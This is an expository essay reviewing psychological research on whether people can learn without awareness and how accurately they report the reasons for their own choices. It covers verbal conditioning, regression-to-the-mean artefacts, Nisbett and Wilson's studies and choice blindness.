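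Even if the result is sound, we can learn little from it about people's reasons. Nobody in the first group had a reason for twitching, because nobody knew they were doing it, but Anna picked up cards deliberately and said why. The man who made rowing movements is closer to her case, since he gave a confident and apparently sincere explanation of his success but was wrong about how he had achieved it.

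### When the experimenter was the subject

Howard Rosenfeld and Donald Baer also used ordinary speech but reversed the roles. Their 1970 paper, *Unbiased and unnoticed verbal conditioning*, developed a "double agent" procedure they had introduced a year earlier.

In the 1969 version, a man conducting an interview believed he was the experimenter and that his job was to reinforce a certain movement by the interviewee. The interviewee was the real experimenter, and made that movement as a reward whenever the interviewer used a particular verbal prompt. By changing which of two prompts he rewarded, the interviewee reversed the interviewer's preference between them seven times. The interviewer was questioned frequently but showed no sign of knowing that his own prompts were changing. He had other, irrelevant ideas about why his attempts to influence the interviewee only sometimes worked.

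He had little motive for the kind of concealment Orne described, because he didn't think he was a subject and so had no reason to protect the study by seeming naive. If he had noticed that one of his prompts produced the movement he wanted, he could have reported it as a success. He might have been embarrassed to find that his interviewee was controlling him, but only if he had seen through the arrangement.

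Seven reversals also make chance an unlikely explanation. But all seven came from one interviewer, and Rosenfeld and Baer had mixed success with other people. They claimed only that some people can be conditioned in this way without awareness. The real experimenter also had to judge the prompts and respond to them in person, and could have unintentionally given other signals.

In the 1970 version, a tape recording replaced the man posing as the subject. The supposed experimenter talked over an intercom to what she thought was a person, asked for nouns one at a time, and awarded points for fluent pronunciation. One track of the tape contained fluently spoken nouns and another contained hesitant ones, so fluent nouns could be used to reinforce a particular way of asking. A recording has no expectations about the result and cannot give unintended cues such as a smile. Behaviorist Book Club's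 online summary, *Unbiased and unnoticed verbal conditioning*, puts the number of participants at two. If that is right, the two versions together show that the effect can occur, but they had far too few participants to show how common it is.

The reversal of roles does not rule out a correlated hypothesis. A person who thought that a gentler tone encouraged fluent speech might have changed her wording along with her tone. She would then have known what she was trying to do, even though she was mistaken about what worked.

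### Tests that could separate the four accounts

A single interview cannot show whether a subject was unaware of the rule, held a correlated hypothesis, forgot the rule or concealed it. These four explanations predict different results if the experimenter changes the conditions. In the table, "change of rule" means that the experimenter starts rewarding a different response without announcing it, for example by saying "right" when Anna picks the card without a dot.

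| Test | Unaware | Correlated hypothesis | Forgot | Concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for a correct report | No more correct reports, apart from lucky guesses | A fuller account of the subject's own rule | Little change, unless she hears about the payment before the task | More correct reports |
| Anonymous questioning | No change | No change | No change | More correct reports if she was embarrassed |
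| Unannounced change of rule | A gradual change in responses | A change once her own rule stops working | A quick change | A quick change |
| Timing of report and performance | Improvement before a correct report, or without one | Improvement when she starts using her own rule | A correct report during the task but not at the end | Improvement without a correct report |

Anonymity would not help if a subject were protecting the study rather than herself, because an anonymous admission would still spoil the results. The experimenter would have to convince her that an admission was useful. Changing the rule works only if the rule is easy to follow, since Irwin and his colleagues found that even informed people improved gradually at completing phrases. Changing the rule also cannot distinguish forgetting from concealment, because in both cases the subject knew the rule while she was using it.

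Experimenters have most often studied the timing of subjects' reports. Postman and Jarrett, DeNike, Verplanck and Hislop all collected subjects' ideas during the task. Asking during the task does not by itself show whether a subject who fails to state the rule is unaware of it or hiding it. But when an experimenter openly asks for the rule, finding it becomes part of the task, and subjects have much less reason to hide it. Concealment is therefore a poor explanation of why Postman and Jarrett's subjects began to improve before they stated the rule.

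Some experimenters have also changed the rule without warning. Wilson and Verplanck switched the rule between plurals and adverbs after a pause, and the double-agent interview tested this more thoroughly, with seven reversals. In both cases behaviour followed the new rule, but the test also requires a record of how quickly each person changed.

These experimenters neglected the most direct tests of concealment. Rosenthal and colleagues had women answer questionnaires outside the experimenter's room, and Page asked for candour in writing, but neither compared anonymous answers with named ones. None of the experiments described so far offered subjects money for stating the rule correctly.

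## Does learning without awareness survive stricter tests?

Paying subjects to be candid would reduce concealment, but even candid subjects can answer only the question they are asked, and only from what they can recall at that moment. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, based two requirements for any test of awareness on these two limits. They applied the requirements to experiments on conditioning, learning in reaction-time tasks and several other kinds of learning, and concluded that nobody had satisfactorily established learning without awareness in any of these areas.

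### What a test of awareness has to do

Shanks and St. John's Information Criterion requires the experimenter to establish that the knowledge he asks about is the knowledge that changed the subject's behaviour. If she improved by using other knowledge, she will have nothing to report about his rule, and he will wrongly conclude that she learned without awareness.

One of their examples is a 1987 experiment by Lewicki and colleagues. A digit appeared in one of the four quarters of a screen, and subjects pressed the matching button as fast as they could. In each set of seven trials, the digit's positions on the first, third, fourth and sixth trials determined its position on the seventh. Across 4,608 sets, subjects became faster on the seventh trial, and they slowed down when the experimenters changed the rules. None could describe a single complete pattern.

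Subjects could have become faster by learning much less than the complete patterns. For example, after the digit appeared in a particular quarter on the sixth trial, two of the quarters were twice as likely as the other two on the seventh. A subject who had learned only this could prepare for the two likelier quarters and be right two times in three, instead of half the time. The experimenters would still have classed her as unaware even if she had told them about this regularity. Shanks and St. John do not show that anyone had noticed it, but Lewicki and colleagues could not rule that out by asking for complete patterns.

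The Sensitivity Criterion requires the awareness test to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, or at least as much of it as the task does. Interviews usually detect less, because subjects must describe the rules from memory, without the screen and buttons they had during the task. In 1978 Nelson found that people could recognise items from a list that they had failed to recall, while a recall test detected nothing that a recognition test had missed. Shanks and St. John therefore recommend making the awareness test as similar to the task as possible, changing only the instructions.

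They accept that many studies, including Lewicki's, have shown that people can do something well and describe it badly. They object only to calling this unconscious learning. For someone deciding whether to believe a stated reason, this concession matters at least as much as their conclusion, because people rarely follow up an explanation with a recognition test in everyday life. Suppose Anna would have picked out the dots as important if the experimenter had shown her the cards again and asked the right question. Her knowledge of the dots might then count as conscious, but her answer about colour would still have left them out.

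### The marked cards and the plural nouns

Thorndike's marked-card experiment may fail the Information Criterion. If the blot made the lines look longer, the subjects correctly reported what guided them. Some subjects might have come to favour "the smudgy ones" without thinking this worth mentioning. To meet the criterion, Thorndike would have had to ask about ideas like these as well as about his own rule.

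The card experiment may also fail the Sensitivity Criterion, because the subject chose between two cards she could see but had to explain her choices in words. To match the two tests more closely, the experimenter could lay out the same pairs again, tell her that length was irrelevant, and ask which card in each pair he would have called "right". If he gives no feedback on her choices, this test cannot teach her the rule.

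But such a test has the opposite weakness. If reward has given her an automatic tendency to pick marked cards, she may pick them here too and be wrongly counted as aware. Shanks and St. John recognise that, in general, unconscious knowledge may affect a test of awareness. Peirce and Jastrow's subjects, who felt they were only guessing about the weights, would pass a test that counted only correct answers.

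The experimenter could reduce this problem by asking for the card he would have called "wrong". A subject who knew about the blot could avoid the marked card, while one who had only an automatic tendency to choose it would still tend to do so. But if the blot made lines look longer, a subject could also avoid the marked card by choosing the line that looked shorter, so the experimenter would still need her estimates of length.

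Shanks and St. John use Greenspoon's plural-noun experiment as an example of a failure of the Information Criterion. They write that Dulany proved his subjects were following a rule about staying in the same category, and so were "perfectly aware" of the contingency that controlled their behaviour. This claim is too strong, because the subjects who mentioned only associations also said more plurals.

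A matched test could separate the two rules, and it would be fairer than Greenspoon's short, late interview. The experimenter could show subjects pairs of words and ask which word in each pair would have been followed by "mmm-hmm". Someone who knew that plurals mattered would choose "emeralds" over "emerald". Someone who had been continuing a series might have no preference between those two, but after "rubies" would choose "emeralds" over "trumpets".

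### Why a non-significant result is not evidence of ignorance

Subjects who do not score significantly better than chance on a suitable test may still have known something. A non-significant result means only that chance could plausibly have produced the scores, and a little awareness might have produced them just as easily.

Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, examined this problem in research on contextual cueing. In these experiments, people search for a T among Ls. Some arrangements repeat, and people gradually find the T faster in those than in new ones. At the end, experimenters usually show people a mix of repeated and new arrangements and ask which ones they have seen before. If people do no better than chance, the experimenters conclude that the learning was unconscious.

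Vadillo and colleagues collected 181 statistical analyses of awareness from 73 articles. Although 78.5 per cent were non-significant, the results as a whole suggest that some participants were aware. If none had been, only about 5 per cent of the analyses should have been significant, but 21.5 per cent were. Participants also scored at least slightly above chance in two thirds of the experiments, whereas luck alone would put them above chance in about half.

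Vadillo and colleagues could calculate the effect size for 96 of the analyses. The pooled estimate was *d*<sub>z</sub> = 0.31, meaning that the average score was 0.31 standard deviations above chance, where the standard deviation measures how much scores varied between people. This effect is small, and the experiments had too few participants to detect it reliably. The median sample was 16 participants, which gives a statistical power of about 21 per cent, meaning that an experiment of that size would detect a real effect this large about one time in five. Raising the power to 80 per cent would require 84 participants.

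A non-significant awareness test in one of these small experiments is only weak evidence that the group was unaware. Suppose a group is equally likely to have no awareness or to have awareness of the size Vadillo and colleagues estimated. With 16 participants, the test will be non-significant 95 per cent of the time if the group has no awareness and 79 per cent of the time if it has that much. A non-significant result therefore lowers the probability that the group has some awareness from 50 per cent to 79/(79 + 95), or about 45 per cent. With 84 participants, the probability would fall to about 17 per cent.

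The science blogger Neuroskeptic (2015), in the post *Evidence for "Unconscious Learning" Questioned*, points out that psychologists demand much less of negative results than of positive ones. They don't accept a positive result if chance would produce it more than 5 per cent of the time, but they accept negative results from tests with very little power. This usually makes them cautious about new claims, but it has the opposite effect when a claim includes a negative result, as claims of learning without awareness do.

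A bias towards publishing significant results probably doesn't explain the pooled effect. It should be most obvious in the least precise experiments, but Vadillo and colleagues found that significant results were more common when the awareness test had more trials. In one experiment by Smyth and Shanks, participants' awareness was significantly above chance over 96 trials but not over 24.

The pooled effect may still be too high. Researchers who found no effect often reported only that the result was non-significant, so Vadillo and colleagues had to leave many of these analyses out of the estimate. They also compared how well the data fit awareness and no awareness. Most experiments fit no awareness somewhat better, but none strongly supported it, while several strongly supported awareness.

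Vadillo and colleagues go further than their data when they conclude that the learning in these experiments was conscious. As with Greenspoon's plurals, a few people can raise a group's average, so some participants may have recognised the arrangements while others learned them without awareness. A participant might also correctly say that she had seen an arrangement before, without knowing that this was why she found the T so quickly. By Shanks and St. John's own Information Criterion, the recognition test may therefore have measured the wrong knowledge. Some of the experimenters asked people to guess where a missing T would have been, which is closer to the knowledge that would speed up a search.

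The argument about statistical power also weakens some of the evidence against Thorndike. Postman and Jarrett, like Spielberger, relied on finding no significant learning among people classed as unaware. That result does not show that these people learned nothing, because a test with too little power can miss learning just as it can miss awareness.

### What happens when experimenters drop the aware subjects?

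Another common approach is to remove the subjects who are aware and see whether the others still learned, as Thorndike and Greenspoon did. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, reports Brewer's count of at least 31 verbal conditioning experiments from the 1950s that divided subjects into aware and unaware. Shanks argues that the approach is unsound because of regression to the mean. People who get extreme scores on an imperfect test will, on average, get less extreme scores when they take it again.

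Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people do the marked-card task. Half know nothing about the blot and pick the marked card in 50 of 100 pairs. The other half have a weak but conscious idea that marked cards are better, so they pick the marked card in 60. Everyone then sees 20 more pairs and says which card the experimenter would have called "right". Those who know nothing will average 10 correct answers, and those with the weak idea will average 12.

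The experimenter classes everyone with 10 or fewer correct answers as unaware. The test is so short that about 24 of the people who have the idea will score 10 or less through bad luck.

| | Know nothing | Have a weak idea | Everyone classed as unaware |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number scoring 10 or less | 59 | 24 | 83 |
| Their average score out of 20 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Expected average if they take the test again | 10.0 | 12.0 | 10.6 |
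| Marked cards picked out of 100 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 52.9 |

The 83 people scored below chance on average because the experimenter had selected people with bad luck as well as people with no knowledge. They seem unaware, but they would average more than 10 if they took the test again, because the bad luck would not last. They also picked the marked card an average of 52.9 times each, and over 8,300 choices luck would produce an average that high in fewer than one in a million experiments. The experimenter would report strong evidence of learning without awareness, although only people who were aware had learned anything.

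A longer test would greatly reduce the error. With 100 pairs instead of 20, only about 3 of the people with the weak idea would score at or below chance, and those classed as unaware would pick about 50.5 marked cards on average.

Shanks gives a general formula for predicting a person's learning from her awareness. If both scores are measured in standard deviations from the group's average, her expected learning score is her awareness score multiplied by the correlation between the two. With a correlation of 0.28, someone one standard deviation below average in awareness should be only 0.28 standard deviations below average in learning. If the whole group learned well, she will appear to have learned quite well too.

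He also tested the idea on data from 40 people in a contextual-cueing experiment. On the first half of an awareness test, 14 of them scored at or below chance, yet they had found the T 116 milliseconds faster in repeated arrangements than in new ones. On the second half, nine improved, two got worse and three stayed the same. Their average score rose by eight percentage points, as we would expect if some of them had been unlucky the first time.

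Regression to the mean predicts that the 14 seemingly unaware people would have a slightly smaller advantage on repeated arrangements than the whole group, which averaged 81 milliseconds, but their advantage was larger. The difference was not significant, and Shanks says it must be due to chance if regression is the only process involved. However, with only 14 people, the comparison had little power to detect a real difference.

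Shanks recommends using one test to select the unaware subjects and a separate one to estimate how aware they are. The odd and even questions of a single test can serve as the two tests. Thorndike and Greenspoon had no such second test, so some of the subjects they classed as unaware may have been more aware than they seemed.

But regression to the mean explains some results better than others. In the invented example, the people classed as unaware learned less than a third as much as those with the weak idea. If only aware people learn, the group classed as unaware can match the aware group only when the test barely distinguishes aware people from unaware ones. Wilson and Verplanck saw no striking difference between students who became aware and those who did not. Either some of their students learned without awareness, or asking them to tell all they could was a very poor test of what they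 knew.

### Clicks, voices and blinks

A 1991 experiment by Svartdal was much like Thorndike's with equal lines. People heard between 4 and 17 clicks and then had to press a button the same number of times. Svartdal told them they would get feedback when the numbers matched, but the feedback actually depended on how fast they pressed. Some had to press faster than they had at first, and others more slowly. Their speed changed in the rewarded direction, but their answers to a structured questionnaire showed no awareness that speed mattered.

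Shanks and St. John reply that a participant might have noticed that resting her hand in a certain position brought more feedback. If that position also made her press faster, she would have been following a correlated hypothesis. They admit that this criticism comes after the fact, and they give no evidence that any participant had such an idea. The criticism shows that Svartdal's experiment is not conclusive, but the result still favours Thorndike until someone finds participants who were using such ideas.

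The two *Reinforcement without awareness* papers (Lieberman et al., 1998) used an even more misleading task. The experimenters told people that the experiment was about extrasensory perception. On each trial, people saw or heard two words and had to choose the one the experimenter was thinking of. The experimenters were actually studying how loudly people spoke. This is a good disguise because someone trying to read the experimenter's mind will mostly form ideas about the words. A correlated hypothesis is still possible, since a person who thought she did better when she felt confident might also have spoken more loudly when she felt confident. To detect this, the experimenters would have to ask about confidence as well as loudness.

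Lieberman et al., who were trying to demonstrate reinforcement without awareness, also concede that most earlier studies that assessed awareness adequately had failed to find the effect.

Experiments on blinking have produced evidence both for and against learning without awareness. In an influential study by Clark and Squire, people heard two sounds, one of which came before a puff of air to the eye. They answered 17 questions about how the sounds and the puff were related, and Clark and Squire classed anyone who got 12 or fewer right as unaware. When the sound and the puff overlapped, unaware people still learned to blink more at the sound that came before the puff. When the two did not overlap, only aware people learned.

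Shanks thinks regression to the mean could explain this. When the sound and the puff overlapped, the correlation between awareness and blinking was about zero, so his formula predicts that the "unaware" people will blink about as much as everyone else. When the sound and the puff did not overlap, the correlation was about 0.7, so the formula predicts much less learning among the unaware.

But the correlation of 0.7 also supports Clark and Squire. A questionnaire that measured mostly luck could not correlate so strongly with anything, so a poor questionnaire is not a good explanation of the zero correlation in the other condition. Shanks accepts that regression does not explain why the correlations differed, but says that Clark and Squire's theory does not either. Their cut-off is a more serious weakness, because someone who gets 12 of 17 questions right may well know something about the connection.

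The later blinking study, *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink*, found no such learning in people who were unaware of the connection.

Shanks and St. John describe experiments by Lovibond (1992) that had a similar result with a different response. Lovibond measured learning by changes in the skin's electrical conductance, which rises when people sweat. People saw pictures of flowers or mushrooms, one of which came before an electric shock. They moved a pointer throughout to show how strongly they expected a shock, and Lovibond interviewed them at the end. Those who showed no awareness with the pointer or in the interview reacted no more strongly to the picture that signalled the shock than to the other one.

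Regression to the mean cannot explain this result, because it tends to produce apparent learning in people classed as unaware, and Lovibond found none. Marinkovic and colleagues used smells to signal the shock and had people rate their expectations during the experiment. Again only the aware people learned, and there was some evidence that their skin began to react only after they became aware. This helps with the problem of timing in the earlier experiments.

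Asking people during the task what they expect can also affect what they learn. In a study by Baeyens and colleagues, people saw pairs of pictures and later had to identify which pictures had gone together. They appeared to be aware of 77 per cent of the pairings if they had been predicting what would come next during the task, and of 18 per cent if nobody had asked them to. Lovibond's pointer did not direct people to any particular picture, but someone who is continually predicting shocks has good reason to look for what precedes them. Thorndike's subjects had no such reason, because they thought they were judging length. The experiments that measure awareness best may therefore be poor tests of whether people learn about things they are not looking for.

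Conclusive evidence of learning without awareness would have to come from people who had no reason to look for the rule and who still scored at chance on a long, matched test that was not used to select them. None of the experiments described here meets that standard. The critics have shown that most of the classic evidence would look much the same if people never learned without awareness, but they have not ruled out such learning.

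Researchers still disagree about whether selecting unaware people or trials after the fact can be made valid. In *Progressing, not regressing*, Yaron, Zeevi and colleagues (2023) proposed a possible solution to regression to the mean. A more recent critique, *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, discusses recommendations for research on unconscious processes by Stockart and a large group of co-authors. The group strongly agreed that researchers should collect all measures on every trial and examine how measurement error might cause trials to be misclassified. They did not vote on whether researchers should select "unconscious" trials afterwards at all.

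## Where do the reasons people give come from?

Even if a stricter test showed that Anna knew about the dot, we would still have to explain why she talked about colour. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people explain their own behaviour much as they would a stranger's, by judging what would plausibly have caused it. This explanation applies well beyond learning experiments.

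Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson started from a contrast. If you ask someone his mother's maiden name, and then how he came up with it, he will usually say that it just came to him. If you ask why he took his job, he will have plenty to say. He apparently cannot observe how he remembered the name, so perhaps he cannot observe how he chose the job either. In that case, his fluent answer must come from somewhere else. Their argument has four steps:

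1. People often fail to report what influenced them, even seconds afterwards, and they name things that had no influence.
2. Outsiders who know only a description of the situation give much the same answers, including the same mistakes.
3. The outsiders cannot see into the person's mind, so they must be relying on general beliefs about what causes what.
4. The person is therefore probably relying on those beliefs too, and is right only when they happen to fit the case.

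Verplanck had dismissed his subjects' answers as rationalizing, but Nisbett and Wilson expected many such answers to be true. A man who says he dislikes a stranger for hitting him is surely right. In their view, he is right because everyone knows that people dislike whoever hits them, so he did not have to observe his dislike forming.

They accepted that people know privately what they feel, attend to and intend. They doubted only that people can observe how these lead to a judgement or a choice.

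### Stockings, detergent and a novel

In their best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When he asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at him.

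Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. They guessed that shoppers look along a row from left to right and wait to choose until they have seen the later items.

As with Thorndike's equal lines, an apparent difference could still have guided the choice. If the last pair a shopper handled seemed the best made, her answer was true when she said so, though she may not have known why it seemed that way. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related objection that sceptical readings of the stocking study fail to identify what introspection is supposed to be about.

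Another of their studies makes forgetting an unlikely explanation. Eighty-one students memorised word pairs, some of which were meant to prompt a particular answer later. For example, "ocean-moon" was meant to make "Tide" a more likely answer when students were asked to name a detergent. Eight such pairs doubled the average frequency of the intended answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. When asked why they had said "Tide", students replied that it was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs.

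When the experimenter asked about the pairs directly, about a third of the students said that the pairs had probably affected them. Nisbett and Wilson compared the number who said this with the number each pair had actually influenced, which they estimated from how many more students gave the intended answer with the pair than without it. The number who claimed an influence ranged from zero to 244 per cent of the estimated number influenced, so for some words far more people claimed an influence than had been influenced.

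People also reported causes that had no detectable effect. In one study, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The cut made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the story, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

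Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their studies show that such mistakes happen, but not how often they happen in ordinary life. They add that their own predictions about which influences would work were no better than their subjects' reports, as we'd expect if psychologists rely on the same general beliefs as everyone else.

### Do outsiders know as much?

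The argument depends mostly on the comparison with outsiders, because mistakes alone could come from faulty introspection. Nisbett and Wilson report a study by Nisbett and Bellows that made this comparison in detail. Women read a long file on someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied whether the file described her as attractive, as having superb academic credentials, as having been in a serious car accident, or as having spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. They also varied whether readers expected to meet her. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, then said how each of the five factors had affected each rating.

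Observers, who never saw the file, answered questions such as how knowing that someone was quite attractive would affect their liking for her. Nisbett and Bellows measured a factor's actual effect by comparing the average ratings of readers whose version of the file included it with those of readers whose version didn't.

| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' answers | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects |
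|---|---:|---:|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers were very accurate about intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson explain this by saying that the culture has clear rules about what should count as a sign of intelligence. It has no such clear rules for liking, and the readers and observers were wrong about liking in similar ways.

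Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is not enough to show awareness. A person should count as aware of what caused her behaviour only if her report is more accurate than an observer's. By this standard, some of the subjects who correctly told Spielberger or Dulany what earned the reinforcement might not have been aware of it, since an observer might have given the same answer.

The low correlations are much weaker evidence than they look. Each is based on only five pairs of averages, one pair for each factor. With so few points, the usual 95 per cent interval around a correlation of 0.14 runs from about −0.85 to 0.91. The figures for liking and flexibility are about as uncertain, so the study doesn't show whether readers knew almost nothing or a great deal about what had affected those ratings.

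Averaging can also hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilled coffee makes half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less by the same amount, and every reader correctly reports how it affected them. The average effect and the average reported effect are then both zero. An observer who guesses that the coffee makes no difference will match the average but be wrong about every reader.

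Smith and Miller reanalysed this study in a 1978 reply and concluded that it instead gave clear evidence that people can access their own mental processes. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report.

A further critique, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), holds that similarity between subjects and observers is a confounded test, because two people can reach the same answer by different routes. A woman sitting in a cold room and a man reading its thermometer through the window will agree about the temperature, but their agreement doesn't show that she can't feel it. Agreement on mistakes is stronger evidence of a shared route, because two independent routes would seldom go wrong in the same way. The argument from similarity therefore depends most on the ratings whose mistakes are hardest to measure with five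 averages.

### A cause that shows only across groups

Smith and Miller's best-known objection is that Nisbett and Wilson expected each person to report a cause that the experimenter could detect only by comparing groups. Suppose, for example, that 100 shoppers each choose one of four identical pairs of stockings, and that the pairs get 10, 20, 30 and 40 choices from left to right. If position had no effect, each pair should get about 25 choices, so as many as 25 of the 40 people who took the pair on the far right might have taken it anyway.

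A shopper who says that position made no difference to her could easily be correct. She made one choice from one arrangement, so she never saw what she would have chosen if the items had been in another order. A student who explains an answer by saying "my mother uses Tide" could just as easily be correct. Since 10 per cent of students gave the intended answers without learning the word pairs, about half of those who gave them after learning the pairs would probably have done so anyway.

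However, the objection does not excuse everyone. In the invented case, position must have influenced at least 20 of the 100 shoppers, because the two pairs on the right received 20 more choices than their share. If nearly all 100 deny that position affected them, about 20 of the denials are false. The shoppers could have said they didn't know. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people may have denied the influence to avoid looking silly, and that in several of their studies another cause may have mattered more than the one they were testing.

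This objection applies less to the learning experiments, because Anna sees many trials and so has the same evidence about the dots as the experimenter. If she still talks only about colour, we cannot excuse her by saying that she saw only one arrangement.

### Thinking aloud and looking back

Nisbett and Wilson's interviewers asked people for reasons after they had acted. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that such questions are much harder to answer than questions about what a person is thinking now. In their model, people who think aloud say whatever they are attending to at that moment. The information is already in their short-term memory, so they have little to work out.

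When a subject is asked afterwards why she did something, the answer may depend on something she never attended to. She can't remember it, so she has to infer it, and like any inference, hers can be wrong. Ericsson and Simon thought this explained the inaccurate reports that others had found. They made a similar point about questions like "How did you do these tasks?" asked at the end of a long experiment. The subject must sum up many trials from incomplete memory, and she may have done the later ones so automatically that there was little to remember.

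Ericsson and Simon concede much of Nisbett and Wilson's case, saying that for many activities people may not have direct access to their reasons, or any access at all. But they draw a different conclusion from it. If the errors come from asking people for information they never had in mind, a better question should get a better answer, and there is no need for a general distrust of what people say about their thoughts.

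Thinking aloud gives better evidence of what a person thought than of what caused her to act. If Anna had murmured "this one's a bit redder" before each choice, we would have good evidence that she was thinking about colour at the time and did not make the reason up afterwards. We would still not know that the colour decided her choice. The dot could have drawn her to a card while she was paying attention to its colour and therefore commenting on it.

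Asking people for a commentary may also change what it is supposed to record. Ericsson and Simon held that this happens only when the instructions make people report something they would otherwise have ignored. Hislop's experiment fits this, because the gap between subjects' stated rules and their sorting disappeared when they had to state a rule before choosing.

### Reasons for choices that people never made

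Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) wrote in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that no programme of experiments had followed up Nisbett and Wilson's article, although it was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness. They had already found a way to show, without comparing groups, that a particular person's stated reason was false.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. The experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one she found more attractive. He then laid the pictures face down and slid the chosen one across the table, and she picked it up and explained her choice. In three of the fifteen pairs, he had hidden a copy of the other face behind each picture. He slid over the copy from behind the chosen picture while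 his sleeve covered the original, so she picked up a photograph of the face she had rejected.

The 120 participants went through 354 of these switches and noticed 46 of them (13 per cent) at the time. Including people who said afterwards that they had noticed raised the total to no more than 26 per cent. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more often than those with two or five seconds, but they still spotted no more than 27 per cent at the time, even when the faces were quite dissimilar. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

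Participants usually went on to explain why they had chosen a face they had in fact rejected. Some named a feature that only the face in their hand had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde, so that feature cannot have produced the choice. Others praised a feature of the face they had originally chosen, such as a smile when the woman in the picture they were holding looked solemn, so their explanation kept something of the original reason. Many answers were too general to assign to either face.

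Three raters scored the reasons for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a switch. They found no difference between reasons given after a switch and reasons for real choices. The two kinds of answer were also about equally long, but they averaged only 38 and 33 characters, and answers as short as "I liked her eyes" leave little room for differences. The finding is better evidence that confidence is a poor sign of truth than that the two kinds of reason are alike.

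Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the switch but were too polite to say so. A later paper, *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, also describes people missing such changes in experiments that took attention, engagement and social effects into account.

Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility, as a radical reading, that made-up reasons are normal and truthful ones the exception. Their experiment doesn't support that much. After a switch, the participant is asked why she chose a face she didn't choose, and she has every reason to trust the experimenter. If she answers by saying what she likes about the picture in front of her, her answer will be false because the experimenter changed the picture. Answering the same way after an ordinary choice may well give a true reason, since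 she is looking at the face she preferred and probably still likes the same things about it.

The choices were also minor, between strangers' faces that people had little reason to remember. A later experiment, *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), suggests that people may keep track of where they reached as well as what they wanted. Participants confidently rejected the face they wanted when they had arrived at it through the wrong action. In the card trick, the unwanted face came from the side to which participants had just pointed, which may be partly why they accepted it.

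### Comparing stated weights with actual choices

Nisbett and Wilson selected causes that people were likely to miss, and the card trick made one kind of mistake almost unavoidable. To find out how well people explain ordinary choices, we need to know what drove those choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) estimated this separately for each person from a long series of decisions.

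Suppose, to use an invented example, that a woman is choosing between two homes that differ only in size and kitchen quality, both scored from 0 to 1. Home A scores 0.8 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen. Home B scores 0.5 and 0.7. The value she places on a home is its size multiplied by the weight she gives to size, plus its kitchen score multiplied by the weight she gives to kitchens. She usually picks the home with the higher value, but less reliably when the values are close:

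probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(*V*<sub>A</sub> − *V*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

*V*<sub>A</sub> and *V*<sub>B</sub> are the values of the two homes. The 10, which is also invented, sets how consistent her choices are. We can then try different weights.

| Weights | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Size 0.8, kitchen 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 60% |
| Size 0.4, kitchen 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 6% |

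If she chooses A, that choice was about ten times as likely under the weights in the first row as under those in the second. One choice leaves many other weights possible, but a hundred choices between different homes narrow them down. We then ask her how much she cared about each feature. If she says size mattered about twice as much as the kitchen, her report agrees with her choices. If she says the reverse, she is wrong about herself, whatever other people do.

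Morris and colleagues used nine attributes and 100 choices per person. (With two attributes, a correlation between stated and estimated weights could only be 1 or −1.) They also allowed for people who simplify, for example by choosing on the basis of a single attribute or by counting every attribute they care about equally. Only 40 per cent of the participants added up graded weights, which earlier studies had assumed everyone does.

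In two studies of hypothetical homes to rent, the average correlations between a person's stated and estimated weights were 0.80 and 0.86. In a study of real films, where people had to watch the trailer of one of the films they had chosen, the average was 0.57. About half the people choosing homes had used just one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding people who used one attribute lowered the three averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were worse at describing their method, which between 35 and 47 per cent identified completely, compared with the 17 per cent expected from guessing.

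Morris and colleagues also compared participants with outside observers, as Nisbett and Wilson had, but gave the observers more advantages. Each observer watched all 100 of one participant's choices and earned money for accurately describing how that person had decided. The participants were not paid for accuracy but still did better. Their average correlations were 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films, and their stated weights explained twice as much of the variation in the estimated weights for homes and five times as much for films.

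This is good evidence against the claim that people know no more than outsiders about why they choose as they do. But it doesn't show that they observe the process directly, because someone may have a private theory about herself ("I hate small homes") that no observer shares. Morris and colleagues found that observers who were demographically similar to the participant did no better, which suggests that participants weren't relying on theories common to their demographic group, though they could still have been relying on personal ones.

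The results surprised specialists. Only three of 147 decision researchers and others in the field predicted a correlation as high as 0.80 for homes, and the average prediction was 0.44.

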